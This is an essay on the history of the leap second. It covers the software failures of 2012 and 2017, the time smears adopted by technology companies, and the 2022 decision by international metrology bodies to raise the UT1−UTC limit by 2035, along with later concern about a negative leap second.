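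"Almost every time we have a leap second, we find something," Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told Wired for *The inside story of the extra second that crashed the web* (2012). He called it a classic case of code that users do not test under normal conditions because it hardly ever runs.

### The airline disruption

The same leap second took down Altéa, a system that hundreds of airlines use for check-in and ground operations. Midnight UTC was ten o'clock on Sunday morning in Sydney. Qantas staff had to handle check-in, reservations and aircraft loading by hand, according to ZDNet's *Qantas suffers delays due to Linux leap second bug*. Qantas said domestic flights were delayed by about an hour and international flights by less, according to Aviation News' *Australian passengers stranded due to computer glitch*. Virgin Australia had two delayed flights.

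Amadeus, the company that runs Altéa, blamed "the Linux bug triggered by the 'leap second'" in a statement to iTnews, quoted in *Qantas outage pinpointed on leap second Linux bug*. In the statement, Amadeus did not explain how the bug had stopped Altéa or how engineers had restored it, and promised only to look for ways to detect such bugs earlier. Altéa was down for less than an hour, according to PhocusWire's *Amadeus admits ALTEA crash was a result of Leap Second bug*.

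### Cloudflare and negative time

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had a smaller failure at the start of 2017 but explained it in more detail. The company helps run the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. According to Graham-Cumming's *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*, the company's DNS software chose among several internal servers based on how quickly each had been answering, which it measured by reading the ordinary clock before and after each request.

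The servers normally answered within a few milliseconds. If a request went out two milliseconds before the leap second and the answer came back two milliseconds into it, the software recorded a response time of −0.996 seconds, because the clock had gone back a second in between. The software combined many measurements for each server, so one bad value did no harm, but several made the combined figure negative. It then used that figure as the upper limit for a random number, and the random number function fails if the limit is below zero.

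At its peak, the fault affected about 0.2 percent of DNS queries to Cloudflare and caused errors in less than 1 percent of web requests. Engineers confirmed the problem at 00:34 UTC, had a fix running on one machine by 00:55 and finished installing it worldwide at 06:45. Changing one character made the software ignore negative times. Graham-Cumming attributed the fault to "the belief that time cannot go backwards". The programming language, Go, did not yet give programmers access to a monotonic clock, although Cloudflare could still have checked for negative values. Go's developers added a monotonic clock later that year.

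### The smear

Google had taken a different approach after the leap second of December 2005, when its engineers noticed that some clusters of machines stopped accepting work. Huston recounts that they ran Google's time servers slightly slow for many hours instead of trying to find every bug before the next leap second. The other machines already made small, frequent corrections to their clocks using the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which distributes time over the internet. They absorbed the extra second through a long series of these corrections, so the leap second code never ran. Google called this a smear.

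Google now recommends a smear from noon to noon UTC, with the leap second in the middle. In that period 86,401 seconds pass, but a smeared clock counts only 86,400, so each of its seconds is about 11.6 parts per million too long. The quartz clocks in most machines are no more accurate than that, and NTP can correct errors of up to 500 parts per million.

Halfway through the smear, just before the leap second, the smeared clock is half a second behind UTC. UTC then inserts its extra second while the smeared clock keeps going, which puts the smeared clock half a second ahead. It continues to run slow until it agrees with UTC again at noon. The smeared clock never shows a 61-second minute, but it is wrong by up to half a second during those 24 hours.

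Other organisations chose different periods, and some spread the correction along a curve instead of evenly:

| Smear | Period (UTC) | Shape | Ahead of UTC at 00:00:00, just after the leap second |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTC-SLS, a proposed standard | 23:43:20 to midnight | Even | 0 |
| Google in 2008 | 04:00 to midnight | Cosine curve | 0 |
| Google from 2012 to 2016 | 14:00 to 10:00 | Even | 0.5 seconds |
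| Google's current plan, and Amazon | 12:00 to 12:00 | Even | 0.5 seconds |
| Bloomberg | Midnight to 00:33:20 | Even | 1 second |
| Meta | Midnight to about 17:00 | Quadratic curve | About 1 second |

Meta's smear starts at midnight and ignores the leap second until then, so its clocks would begin the new day a full second ahead of UTC. An event at 00:00:00 UTC would have a time stamp of about 00:00:00.5 at Google and 00:00:01 at Meta. Google's clocks would be back on UTC at noon, and Meta's five hours later. These figures are calculated from the companies' published methods, but no leap second has occurred since Meta described its version in 2022.

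Amazon's and Google's clocks did disagree by a smaller amount on 31 December 2016. Amazon started its smear at noon and Google started at 14:00, by which time Amazon's clocks were already 83 milliseconds slow. Amazon also used more than one method within its own cloud. Jeff Barr of Amazon wrote in a notice to customers that its Windows machines followed the smear, but most of its RDS databases would show 23:59:59 twice.

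Meta had good reason to choose a long smear, which keeps the steps small. Hundreds of its time servers smear simultaneously, and if they differ too much, other machines may treat some of them as faulty and ignore them. Bloomberg's smear gets clocks back to UTC in just over half an hour but slows them by 500 parts per million, the most that NTP can handle, and UTC-SLS would need to slow them by twice that.

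Computers do not follow a smear exactly. In a test by the clock manufacturer Meinberg (*NTP Leap Smearing Test Results*), a computer that rarely checked its time server was off by up to 32 milliseconds. The error peaked about an hour and a half after a linear smear had ended, because the computer was still running slow.

Some programmers saw early that smears needed a common rule. In 2015 Colebourne called for an international standard and suggested calling the resulting time scale UT-86400. UTC-SLS was an earlier written method, but it "didn't take", according to *Leap seconds in the news*, a message to the mailing list that maintains the world's time zone data. Google's later recommendation had more success, at least with Amazon. The smears were rival time scales of the kind that supporters of abolishing the leap second had warned about, and for most of a day their users took them for UTC.

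### Trading and the accuracy of time stamps

The leap second of June 2015 was the first to fall within normal trading hours since electronic trading took over the markets, according to Fortune (2015). The owner of the New York Stock Exchange suspended operations for 61 minutes. Markets in Japan, South Korea and Australia used different kinds of smear. Victor Yodaiken claimed in Markets Media's *Leap second poses systems challenge* that a series of market failures had accompanied all the recent leap seconds, but he had an interest in saying so because he sold timing software to financial firms.

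Regulators have since made smears harder to use in trading. *Quantum Protocols for Time Synchronisation and Distribution* (2026), a review of timing technology, gives the limits. Since January 2018 the European Union has required high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of UTC. American exchanges have the same limit, and American broker-dealers have a limit of 50 milliseconds. A clock on Google's smear exceeds the 100-microsecond limit in less than nine seconds and the 50-millisecond limit in 72 minutes. Its largest error is 5,000 times the stricter limit. A trading firm that used the smear would have to convert its time stamps back to UTC, for which Google provides software, or keep separate clocks.

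Borrill (2026) uses high-frequency trading as an example in *Why Synchronized Time is a Fiction*, a conceptual essay with no measurements of leap seconds or markets. He reinterprets a 2018 Stanford experiment in which some data packets appeared to arrive before they were sent, and argues from relativity that distant clocks can agree only by convention. On this view, a legal time stamp records which clock the parties have agreed to trust, and servers that stamp incoming trades will always put some of them in inconsistent orders.

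Borrill regards both leap seconds and smears as corrections to a convention. If he is right, abolishing leap seconds would not make time stamps any truer, and the ordering problem he describes would remain. But a convention works only while everyone follows it, and the smears did real harm by departing from the shared one.

### The technology companies' campaign

In July 2022 two Meta engineers, Oleg Obleukhov and Ahmad Byagowi, called for an end to new leap seconds. Google, Microsoft and Amazon supported the effort, as did two standards agencies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta and other tech giants want to ditch the leap second* (2022).

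Meta argued that leap seconds had suited scientists and the telecommunications industry in 1972 but no longer suited anyone very well. Scientists often used TAI or UT1 instead, and digital systems had to cope with an event too rare for engineers to get used to. Smearing had not removed the danger, because a time server that restarted during a smear could come back with either the old time or the new one and pass the error on. Satellite navigation systems announced leap seconds in different ways, and a server that lost its satellite signal at the wrong moment could miss the announcement. A company that smeared its public time servers could not join the shared pools most of the internet used, because those pools did not smear. Meta also warned about a negative leap second, which nobody had tested on a large scale.

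These detailed operational complaints from people who run very large networks are the most persuasive part of the case. As evidence of actual harm, Meta gave older examples, the Reddit outage of 2012 and the Cloudflare fault of 2017. Engineers had long since repaired both, and Meta gave no estimate of costs. In *Meta engineers oppose leap seconds*, a contributor to the time zone mailing list found no new technical material in the post. Meta also wrote that the existing 27 leap seconds would be "enough for the next millennium". That depends on how large a gap people will accept between clock time and the Earth's rotation, since under the American proposal of 2005, the first leap hour was expected around the year 2600.

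Meta's later experience strengthened its argument about smears. *How Precision Time Protocol (PTP) handles leap seconds* (2025) explains that Meta had begun using a protocol that synchronises clocks to within nanoseconds, for which its old smear was too coarse. Meta designed a second smear, which shifts the time by one nanosecond every 62.5 microseconds and takes just over 17 hours. The two smears can differ by more than 100 microseconds, the full European allowance for a trading clock. A job that should run every minute is off by almost a millisecond after its first minute. Meta now advises users of the new service to work in TAI, but admits that most of them still have to convert to UTC somewhere.

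Not all programmers agreed with the companies. In an open letter to the ITU, *Make the Leap Second First-Class*, Howard (2023) argued that people invented timekeeping to serve humans, and asked for computing systems to support leap seconds properly.

### Systems that rely on a small gap

Ending leap seconds would protect software that handles them badly, but it could cause failures in software that assumes UTC always stays within a second of Earth time. Meta itself acknowledged that older astronomical equipment and software would need changes. Telescope-pointing programs are the best-known example.

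Radio time signals have a more definite limit, because the ITU's code for the gap between UTC and the Earth's rotation only goes up to 0.8 seconds. Once the gap is larger, a station that keeps using the code can only send a wrong value or stop stressing the pulses. A minute with no stressed pulses means a gap of zero, so an old receiver that still decoded the signal would apply no correction and give no warning.

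Celestial navigators need universal time to within 0.2 seconds, according to Finkleman and colleagues. An error of that size moves a ship's calculated position by about 90 metres at the equator. UTC alone never guaranteed this accuracy. Navigators who wanted it already had to add the correction broadcast by radio code, so losing that code matters more to them than losing the leap second.

Users who know they need UT1 rather than UTC can already get it. Many observatories download UT1−UTC from the IERS and correct their software automatically. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a time server that supplies UT1 over the internet, but it had only 16 registered users in 2017. Hardly anyone may need UT1, or most people who need it may still have been using UTC as a substitute without thinking about it. Those people would be the ones at risk, and they would have had no reason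 to register.

Some equipment depends on leap seconds continuing. Certain Motorola satellite receivers gave the wrong date for a second on 28 November 2003 because their software failed if 256 weeks passed without a new leap second being scheduled. GLONASS, the Russian satellite system, would also need changes if leap seconds ended, because its time follows them.

Failures of these kinds would be slower than the ones in 2012 and harder to notice. When a leap second crashes a server, engineers know the exact moment and start work that night. A telescope running an uncorrected program would point slightly further from its target each year, and its operators might blame the motors or the mounting before they thought of the clock. But a gap that grows by less than a second a year would give them time to look for the cause.

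### The rule and the software

The Cloudflare fault was mainly a programming error. Clocks can go backwards for other reasons, such as when an administrator corrects a fast clock. A single check would have caught the negative value. The Linux faults of 2008 and 2012 were also programming errors. Stultz triggered a leap second artificially after the event, so a test laboratory could have done it beforehand.

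But the rule made such errors much harder to find. The IERS added no leap seconds between January 1999 and December 2005, and only three from then through June 2012. Developers rewrote large parts of Linux between leap seconds, and the leap second code then ran for one second on millions of machines at once. Huston pointed out that programmers usually find a bug sooner if the code runs more often. A leap second every month would probably have caused fewer failures than one every few years. Programmers also could not build in the dates beforehand, as they can with leap days, so every machine needed a new announcement for each leap second.

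Two standards also conflicted, which was not the fault of individual programmers. The ITU's recommendation requires some minutes to have 61 seconds, and the Unix standard requires every day to have 86,400. Linux could not satisfy both without giving two seconds the same number. The ITU could have removed the conflict by ending leap seconds, as could a revised Unix standard that changed how computers count time, but neither change was easy because so many systems relied on each standard. The companies' smears avoided the conflict but left both standards unchanged.

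The damage engineers documented was modest compared with the warnings about air traffic control a decade earlier. The outages at Reddit and Amadeus lasted less than an hour, and Cloudflare lost a small fraction of its traffic. Strowes concluded in *Reviewing the 2016 Leap Second* that leap seconds always uncover bugs, but that software bugs also cause many longer outages unrelated to time. Huston described the failures of 2012 but was not sure that the decision to keep or drop the rule should be based on them alone. Preparing for each leap second may have cost companies more than the failures did, though none of them published a figure.

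Better software could have prevented most of these failures, but only on machines that someone still maintains. The TymServe 2100, an older time server, applies a leap second as soon as it receives the announcement, which can be months early. Its manufacturer no longer supports it and has not issued a fix. Abolishing leap seconds would protect owners of such equipment without requiring them to do anything. But owners of equally neglected receivers and telescope programs that need UTC to stay close to the Earth's rotation would have to find them and fix or replace them.

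## A change of forum and a decision in principle, 2015 to 2023

While companies were repairing their software and running smears, the argument over the leap second rule moved from the ITU to the bodies of the Metre Convention. This happened over eight years, through several resolutions and one agreement, and the ITU could have delayed the change at any point in that time.

### The 2015 request for joint work

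Elizabeth Gibney wrote in Scientific American's *The Leap Second's Time Is Up* that the ITU "effectively ceded" the decision to the CGPM in 2015. Delegates to that year's World Radiocommunication Conference were more guarded. In ITU's *Definition of time scale and dissemination of time signals via radiocommunication systems* (2015), they asked ITU-R to work more closely with the BIPM, the CIPM and the CGPM, study possible time scales more widely, and produce one or more proposals in time for the 2023 conference. They also recorded that UTC was equivalent to mean solar time at the prime meridian for most practical purposes of the Radio Regulations. Many opponents of change wanted to keep that link.

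They also called for a "dialogue concerning the expertise of each organization", with good reason. ITU's *Content and structure of time signals to be disseminated by radiocommunication systems* (2022), a report written in response to the 2015 resolution, describes how the responsibilities had become tangled. An ITU committee wrote the UTC rule in 1970. A bureau at the Paris Observatory maintained the time scale until 1988, when the work began to move to the BIPM. The CGPM endorsed UTC in 1975 but never defined it. It had asked the CIPM to define TAI in 1971, but more than forty years later TAI still had no complete official definition either.

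### The definitions of 2018 and the agreement of 2020

The CCTF, the committee that advises the CIPM on time, met earlier than usual, in June 2017, to prepare the missing definitions, and the CGPM adopted them in *On the definition of time scales* (2018). These defined UTC as "a time scale produced by the BIPM" that runs at the same rate as TAI and differs from it by a whole number of seconds.

This definition does not include the 0.9-second limit. If the IERS never orders another leap second, UTC will stay 37 seconds behind TAI and still meet the definition, because 37 is a whole number. The CGPM could therefore change the limit later without redefining or renaming UTC. In the same resolution, the CGPM recommended that all the organisations involved consider the "present limitation" on UT1−UTC together. It also acknowledged that UTC could be used to measure time intervals only when no leap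 second fell within them.

The ITU and the BIPM then set out their relationship in a *Memorandum of Understanding*. Wynand Louw, president of the CIPM, and Mario Maniewicz, director of the ITU's radio bureau, signed it on 29 and 30 June 2020. The memorandum describes the BIPM's role as "defining and realizing" reference time scales and ITU-R's role as setting standards for time signals. Each organisation can attend the other's specialist meetings about time but cannot vote. The agreement is explicitly not binding, and either side can end it with six months' notice.

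The 2018 resolution, the agreement and the ITU's later resolution of 2023 together give this division of powers:

| Body | Powers |
|---|---|
| CGPM | Defines UTC and, since 2022, decides the maximum of UT1−UTC |
| CIPM | Supervises the BIPM and drafts proposals for the CGPM |
| BIPM | Computes UTC |
| ITU-R | Sets the content and structure of radio time signals, including the code for UT1−UTC, and revises its own recommendation |
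| World Radiocommunication Conference | Revises the Radio Regulations, which refer to UTC |
| IERS | Measures UT1−UTC, and decides and announces each leap second |

Before 2022, none of these texts gave any one body the power to set the maximum gap. The 0.9-second limit was in an ITU recommendation, and in 2018 the CGPM had only asked everyone to review it. The CGPM gained the power in practice by using it in 2022, and the ITU accepted the result a year later. Until then, the outcome was uncertain. Felicitas Arias, who had retired as head of the BIPM's time department, told Gibney that the ITU still controlled how UTC reached its users and could argue that the time was not right. "This is the thing that makes us a little bit nervous," she said.

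### Three scenarios

The CCTF began its consultation in October 2020 and ran an online questionnaire from November 2020 to February 2021, according to a timeline from BIPM. In a background paper for the 2022 conference, CCTF (2022) reported more than 200 replies, about 80 percent of which supported some kind of action. "Some action" covered several quite different policies. The committee had invited national measurement institutes, the laboratories that contribute to UTC, its partner organisations and other interested parties, and had supplied presentations and videos to introduce the subject. People who produce UTC for a living were probably overrepresented, as people who study the Earth's rotation had been in 2002.

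In March 2021 the committee compared three options. It could do nothing, which would end a long discussion and spare astronomers and radio stations any changes. It could propose ending leap seconds in 2030 with no upper limit on the gap between clocks and the Earth's rotation, leaving future generations to decide how and when to bring clocks back into line. Or it could propose deciding in 2022 to raise the limit in 2030, then deciding in 2026 what the new limit would be. The committee listed "some additional years of discussion" as a disadvantage of this two-step plan but strongly preferred it, because the extra time would allow proper planning and scientists might meanwhile learn to predict the Earth's rotation better.

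The committee was also worried about its own future. It warned that if nothing changed, "commercial IT giants" would set the time standards for new applications, and the BIPM and the national institutes could lose their standing as the source of official time. The worry had some basis, because the ITU's telecommunications branch, which is separate from ITU-R, had recently recommended GPS time to network operators who needed a scale without leap seconds. The branch was steering these users away from UTC while ITU-R maintained the leap second rule that made them want to leave. Judah Levine, an American physicist who helped draft the 2022 resolution, pointed out that the US military runs GPS time "without worldwide oversight".

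### Resolution 4, clause by clause

The CGPM met in Versailles from 15 to 18 November 2022. Its fourth resolution, *On the use and future development of UTC* (2022), mostly lists problems with leap seconds. They risk "serious malfunctions" in satellite navigation, telecommunications and power systems. Network operators have devised their own methods of handling them, with no agreed standard, and the resulting confusion threatens UTC's position as the single reference and the role of the national institutes. The Earth had also begun to turn faster, so a negative leap second might become necessary. The CGPM wrote that nobody had "foreseen or tested" one, although the ITU's rule provides for it.

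After giving these reasons, the CGPM decided only that the maximum value of UT1−UTC "will be increased in, or before, 2035". It did not explicitly abolish the leap second or say how large the gap could become. Until the increase took effect, the IERS would keep applying the old limit.

The CGPM then gave the CIPM four tasks, to be done in consultation with the ITU and other affected organisations. The first was to propose a new maximum that would keep UTC continuous for at least a century. Levine told Agence France-Presse that the gap might reach a minute in 50 to 100 years, so even a limit of one minute could be too small. Nicolas Dimarcq, the president of the CCTF, had mentioned a minute, an hour and no limit as possibilities when he presented the draft. The CGPM left the choice to its 2026 meeting.

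The CIPM also had to plan how to put the new limit into effect by 2035, suggest how often the CGPM should review it afterwards, and prepare a draft resolution for the 2026 meeting. The reviews would give governments that were unsure about the long term a formal occasion to reopen the question. The states had already committed themselves to an increase, and if they could not agree on a number in 2026, they would still have at least one more regular meeting before 2035. The CGPM also encouraged the BIPM to find out which services that broadcast or publish UT1−UTC would need updating.

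### GLONASS and Russia's request

Russia wanted more time because of its satellite navigation system, GLONASS. GPS, the European system Galileo and the Chinese system BeiDou keep time scales that ignore leap seconds. In 2022 GPS and Galileo were 18 seconds ahead of UTC and BeiDou was 4 seconds ahead. GLONASS instead uses the Russian version of UTC plus three hours, and its operators add each leap second on the date the IERS announces. Apart from the three-hour offset, they keep GLONASS time within 8 nanoseconds of Russian UTC, and therefore within a second of UT1. The satellites also broadcast a correction for the remaining difference from UT1, as ITU describes.

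GLONASS had already gone from January 1999 to December 2005 without a leap second, so a long period without one is not a problem in itself. Problems are more likely when UT1−UTC exceeds a second, because equipment built for a smaller gap may be unable to represent a larger one, as with the ITU's radio code. TechSpot's *Software engineers and timekeepers rejoice*, relaying a New York Times report, describes GLONASS satellites as hard-coded to account for leap seconds. Arias thought Russia might need new satellites and ground stations.

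That would be a large job. By late 2023 the system had 26 satellites of three generations, and suppliers were shipping more than 25 million new receivers a year in Russia alone, according to *GLONASS the decade of transition to CDMA signals* (2023). Neither source gives a cost, and many of those receivers also use other satellite systems, so far fewer might need changes. Still, Russia had built its system to follow the international rule and now faced the expense of changing it, while countries whose systems bypassed the rule had little to do.

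Russia proposed an amendment before the meeting, according to *27th session of the General Conference on Weights and Measures* by GUM, the Polish measurement office. *Global timekeepers vote to scrap leap second by 2035* (Lawler, 2022) quotes Patrizia Tavella, the head of the BIPM's time department, as saying that Russia was opposed "not on principle" but because it wanted to wait until 2040. The Polish delegate in Versailles thought the bigger problem was that the Russian text would have started continuous UTC "no earlier than 2040" and had no final date, so the change might have come in 2050 or later. Setting only an earliest date would have been another postponement, rather than the five-year delay that a fixed date of 2040 would have meant for the other countries.

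### The vote in Versailles

BIPM's *Proceedings of the 27th meeting of the CGPM* (2022) record a debate in which every speaker supported the draft and some wanted to go faster than it required. Canada called for speed, reminding the meeting that the CCTF had originally recommended a change no later than 2030, and France and the United States supported the call. Israel, Italy and the Netherlands also spoke in favour of the draft. An Italian delegate, an astrophysicist, called the leap second a nightmare for observatories, although the needs of observatories had been among the best-known reasons for keeping it.

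The most striking statement came from Britain, which had led the opposition at the ITU since 2004. Its delegate now said that the different methods of handling leap seconds threatened critical infrastructure, and that he was "personally delighted" that his government would vote for the resolution. In 2012, Canada had also wanted to keep the leap second.

On the afternoon of 18 November, the CGPM adopted the resolution by a show of hands, in the hall and online. Russia voted against it and Belarus abstained. The proceedings give neither a reason for the Belarusian abstention nor a count of the votes in favour. Fourteen of the 64 member states had missed the roll-call vote on the budget that morning. If attendance was similar in the afternoon, a little under fifty voted in favour. TechSpot wrote that every country except Russia and Belarus had voted for the resolution, which can hardly be true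 of all the member states.

The CGPM adopted the operative clauses of the draft that the CIPM had circulated in February. Neither Russia nor the governments that wanted an earlier date had changed them. Under the rules for the meeting, consensus meant the absence of sustained opposition "to substantial issues". After the vote the president remarked that nobody was questioning the substance of the resolution, only the timing, and by that account the Russian vote did not break the consensus.

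### The ITU's answer in Dubai

A year later the World Radiocommunication Conference met in Dubai and took up the question that the 2015 conference had postponed. The delegates revised the 2015 resolution, and the new version, ITU's *Definition of time scale and dissemination of time signals via radiocommunication systems* (2023), formally recognised the CGPM's decision. It left leap seconds in force until continuous UTC began, "possibly in 2035", and told ITU-R to help the metrology bodies choose the new limit and to prepare revisions of its own texts.

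The delegates also made some smaller changes to the 2015 version. In 2015 they had made the BIPM responsible for the second and for disseminating it through "the reference time scale". In 2023 they named that scale as UTC and made the BIPM responsible for establishing and maintaining it. They dropped the statement that UTC was equivalent to mean solar time. They decided to keep the name UTC, although the Turin colloquium had opposed doing so twenty years earlier. The 2015 list of organisations to be informed had still left out software specialists, but the 2023 list included the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

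The delegates wrote that the new maximum "should be no less than 100 seconds", given the limits of the systems that would broadcast it. They listed this under considerations rather than decisions, which made it a strong preference but not a condition. It fitted the CGPM's requirement fairly well, because if the gap grows by a minute in 60 to 90 years, it takes 100 to 150 years to reach 100 seconds.

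The conference also noted that a new tolerance would need a transition of up to 15 years to allow for the intended lifespan of equipment. The awkwardly worded clause is most naturally read as giving radio systems until 2035 to be able to broadcast the larger gap, or until 2040 at the latest where operators could not replace existing equipment sooner. Stations that used the old code therefore had a deadline for replacing it. Russia had asked for 2040 in Versailles, but the resolution does not mention Russia or GLONASS, and its 2040 deadline applies to broadcasting the gap, not to the start of continuous UTC.

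### Why the deadlock ended

The CGPM's different decision rule is the simplest explanation, but it probably only saved some time and argument. Russia's objection would have blocked the draft in an ITU study group, whereas the CGPM only recorded it. But the draft could then have gone from the study group to the next Radiocommunication Assembly, where a majority as large as the one in Versailles would have carried it easily. Nor would the CGPM's rule have secured the adoption of the 2012 proposal. With a third of the governments opposed and another third undecided, a president could not have declared a consensus under either organisation's rules.

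Who attended may have mattered more than the rule. Officials from national measurement institutes led many of the delegations in Versailles, including those of the United States, Canada and Australia. They knew the subject, and their institutes stood to lose influence if users abandoned UTC. The special procedure also encouraged the CIPM to bring forward only urgent proposals on which "a consensus can easily be reached", so most of the persuasion had to happen before the meeting. The CCTF had spent two years on that work, holding online meetings and workshops, with an ITU representative taking part.

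The documents show directly that it helped to settle which body had the authority to decide. When the delegates in Dubai recognised the CGPM's decision, they cited both the 2018 definition and the 2020 agreement. Arias said that the ITU's own working group had agreed with the CGPM's proposal. Without this preparation, a government that disliked the result could have argued that the CGPM had no right to change an ITU limit. But governments still had to choose their positions, and the settled question of authority cannot by itself explain why Britain changed its mind.

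The evidence that computer failures changed minds is weaker than one might expect. Nobody in the recorded debate on the draft mentioned the Linux faults of 2012, Cloudflare or any other outage. In a separate discussion of electricity grids, Gert Rietveld, who chaired the committee on electrical measurement, warned that a wrongly applied leap second could cause a blackout, but the real blackout he described, in North America almost two decades earlier, came from a lack of measurements in the control room. Dimarcq and the British delegate concentrated on the workarounds, which had multiplied since 2012 and had produced several incompatible versions of the time. France and Israel added the possibility of a negative leap second, which had hardly come up in the ITU's earlier debates. Both risks had grown while the ITU was studying the question, so the failures probably mattered mainly because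 they had led companies to invent the smears.

The 2022 resolution made a real concession by allowing a transition of up to thirteen years, when the ITU's 2011 draft would have given users five. Tavella called 2035 the "best compromise" between countries that wanted 2025 or 2030 and Russia, which wanted 2040. Russia still did not vote for the resolution, and Canada, France and the United States wanted a shorter transition. The extra time may have reassured other governments, but the proceedings are not enough to establish that.

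There is better evidence that it helped to agree on the principle before the size of the new limit. The CCTF chose this order deliberately in 2021, knowing that it would take longer. This let governments that preferred a minute, an hour or no limit vote for the same text. It also meant that the 2022 text loosened the link between UTC and the Earth's rotation, whereas the 2011 draft would have ended it along with leap seconds. The CCTF could assure governments that Greenwich would remain the reference for longitude and that the public would notice nothing for centuries. The British government had worried about Greenwich time, so this text was easier for it to support, although no British official gave that as the reason.

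The American proposal of 2004 kept a distant link with the Earth's rotation through the leap hour, but it failed because governments did not yet accept the principle of ending leap seconds. By 2015 China, Japan, Australia and South Korea favoured ending them, and by 2022 Britain and Canada did too. Postponing the choice of a new limit could not have produced a majority on its own, but it kept this larger group together when a dispute over a minute or an hour could have divided it.

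## The risk of a negative leap second and the vote of October 2026

In 2022 the CGPM decided to raise the limit on UT1−UTC by 2035, and left the new limit and the exact date to its next meeting. The thirteen years looked like a concession to countries that had equipment to replace. By 2025 the people drafting the next resolution thought it was dangerous to wait that long, because the Earth was turning faster and they might have to remove a second from UTC before 2035.

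### Why the Earth sped up

Several processes change the length of the day at once. Tidal friction, the drag that the Moon's pull creates in the oceans, slows the Earth's rotation. Land that lay under ice sheets in the last ice age is still rising, which moves rock back towards the poles and speeds up the rotation a little. Winds and ocean currents can speed it up or slow it over months and years. The liquid core exchanges momentum with the solid mantle around it, so if the core slows, the mantle and crust speed up. Over thousands of years tidal friction has the larger effect and the days get longer, but for a few decades the core's effect can be greater.

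After the leap second of 2016, UT1 kept falling behind UTC until around June 2020, when it began to gain. Dimarcq and Tavella (2025), in *Report from the CCTF*, a presentation to the member states, put the gain at about 0.2 seconds every three years, which means the average day was nearly 0.2 milliseconds shorter than 86,400 seconds. They asked whether UT1−UTC might reach 0.6 seconds in ten years. That would probably be enough for a negative leap second, because the IERS acts well before the gap reaches 0.9 seconds.

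A negative leap second would be safer than an ordinary one in one respect, because clocks would skip a second instead of repeating one, so no program would measure a negative duration. But a task that took 0.2 seconds across the jump would seem to have taken 1.2 seconds, and a job due at exactly 23:59:59 might not run at all. All 27 leap seconds so far have added a second, so engineers have had no chance to find faults in the code that removes one. According to BIPM (2025), the main fears are that some systems might apply the change wrongly, ignore it or crash, and end up a second out from everything they communicate with.

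### Agnew's forecast

In March 2024 Duncan Agnew, a geophysicist at the University of California San Diego, published a forecast in *Nature* titled *A global timekeeping problem postponed by global warming*. He wanted to separate the effect of melting ice on the Earth's rotation from the effect of the core. Satellites that measure the Earth's gravity show how much ice Greenland and Antarctica are losing. The ice lies close to the Earth's axis, and the meltwater spreads through the oceans, mostly further from the axis. This slows the rotation, as spinning skaters slow down when they stretch out their arms.

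Agnew removed this effect from the measured rotation. That left a steady trend since 1972, which he attributed to the liquid core slowing down and the rest of the planet speeding up. He then extrapolated the trends for the core and the other processes, and forecast that UTC would need a negative leap second by 2029 under the existing rule. If polar melting had not accelerated, it would have needed one in 2026.

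The forecast depends on the core continuing to behave as it has since 1972. Nobody can observe the core's rotation directly over such a period, so Agnew inferred it from what the other effects left unexplained. The pace that Dimarcq and Tavella reported in October 2025 also points to the mid-2030s instead of 2029. They showed the member states both Agnew's dates and the view of Leonid Zotov and colleagues, who thought that no reliable long-term prediction was possible.

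### The BIPM's estimate

The BIPM and the IERS invited specialists in the Earth's rotation to two workshops, on 13 and 27 March 2025. None had a complete model. Each model covered one or a few effects, such as sea level, tidal friction or the core, and one approach was purely statistical. G. Tagliaferro of the BIPM combined the results into charts showing how likely a negative leap second was, according to the CIPM's *Session II of the 114th meeting* (2025).

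The workshops put the chance of a negative leap second before 2035 at 25 to 30 percent, and the chance of an ordinary, positive one slightly higher. If it is unlikely that both will occur, the chance of no leap second at all is about 40 percent. The specialists therefore could not say with confidence even which way UTC would need correcting.

Public accounts mostly used the top of the range and left out the positive leap second. *International timekeepers to vote on changing the leap second* (Gometz, 2026) reports a figure of 30 percent from Patrizia Tavella, the head of the BIPM's time department, but also calls a negative leap second "likely" before 2035. On the BIPM's own figures, it was less likely than not. The CGPM had already mentioned the possibility in 2022, and the workshops estimated its probability.

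### What the users answered

The CCTF's strategic planning group set up a task group on continuous UTC in May 2023. BIPM's *Establishment of a CCTF Task Group* (2023) lists the task group's partners, including the laboratories that contribute to UTC, the operators of satellite navigation systems, the International Astronomical Union, the ITU and the IERS. After the 2025 workshops, the CCTF had more specific questions for users: how a negative leap second would affect telecommunications, energy, transport, finance and space activities, whether commercial equipment could handle one, and whether a 10, 20 or 30 percent probability of one would be acceptable for national infrastructure.

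The regional organisations of measurement institutes circulated these questions in their countries. The European organisation found no evidence that commercial equipment was fully prepared, and it wanted the change in 2027 or 2028. Its Asia-Pacific counterpart warned that cheap equipment, or equipment more than ten years old, might not cope. Institutes in the Americas feared that delay would discourage people from using UTC. African respondents had no objection to an earlier date. A committee of the ITU's telecommunications branch sent a formal statement on 26 June 2025, and several companies sent their own. Industrial groups had tested commercial equipment and found that most could not handle a negative leap second correctly.

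Russia's reply was more guarded but not hostile. Russia shared the concern about telecommunications, transport, finance and energy, and pointed out that nobody had confirmed in practice that systems would remain stable. Its final position would depend on consultations with the affected ministries.

Tavella summed up the users' answer for Gometz: "No, even 10 percent risk is too much." This is fairly strong evidence of what users want, because it came from every region and from industry as well as the institutes, but it is weak evidence of how much harm a negative leap second would do. Dimarcq and Tavella reported that preventive work would cost "hundreds of billions", but gave no currency or calculation. Some users expected no problems, though nobody felt completely comfortable. People who run synchronised networks also had little reason to accept any risk when an earlier end to leap seconds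 would cost most of them nothing.

The measurement institutes had their own reasons to act quickly. In June 2025 the director of the BIPM, Martin Milton, told the CIPM that if the bureau removed a second, many users would look for another timing system and the national institutes would lose their role in world time. Noël Dimarcq, the president of the CCTF, gave a similar warning about delay. The CCTF had expressed the same fear in 2021, but now there was a possible date for it.

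### From 100 seconds to an hour

The 2022 resolution required a limit that would keep UTC continuous for at least a century. The task group narrowed the choice to two limits. Dimarcq and Tavella presented these as 100 seconds (or perhaps five minutes), which would last about a century, and one hour, which would last about a millennium. The smaller limit would have met both the CGPM's requirement and the radio conference's preference for at least 100 seconds. But industrial users wanted a time scale with no future adjustment, and a correction of 100 seconds would be far more disruptive than a leap second.

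Dimarcq and Tavella described a limit of one hour as "similar to No limit". Some applications still need a stated maximum, because engineers have to decide how many digits to reserve for UT1−UTC in a code. For everyone else, the CCTF relied on the familiar argument that time zones and summer time already make clocks differ from solar time by an hour or more.

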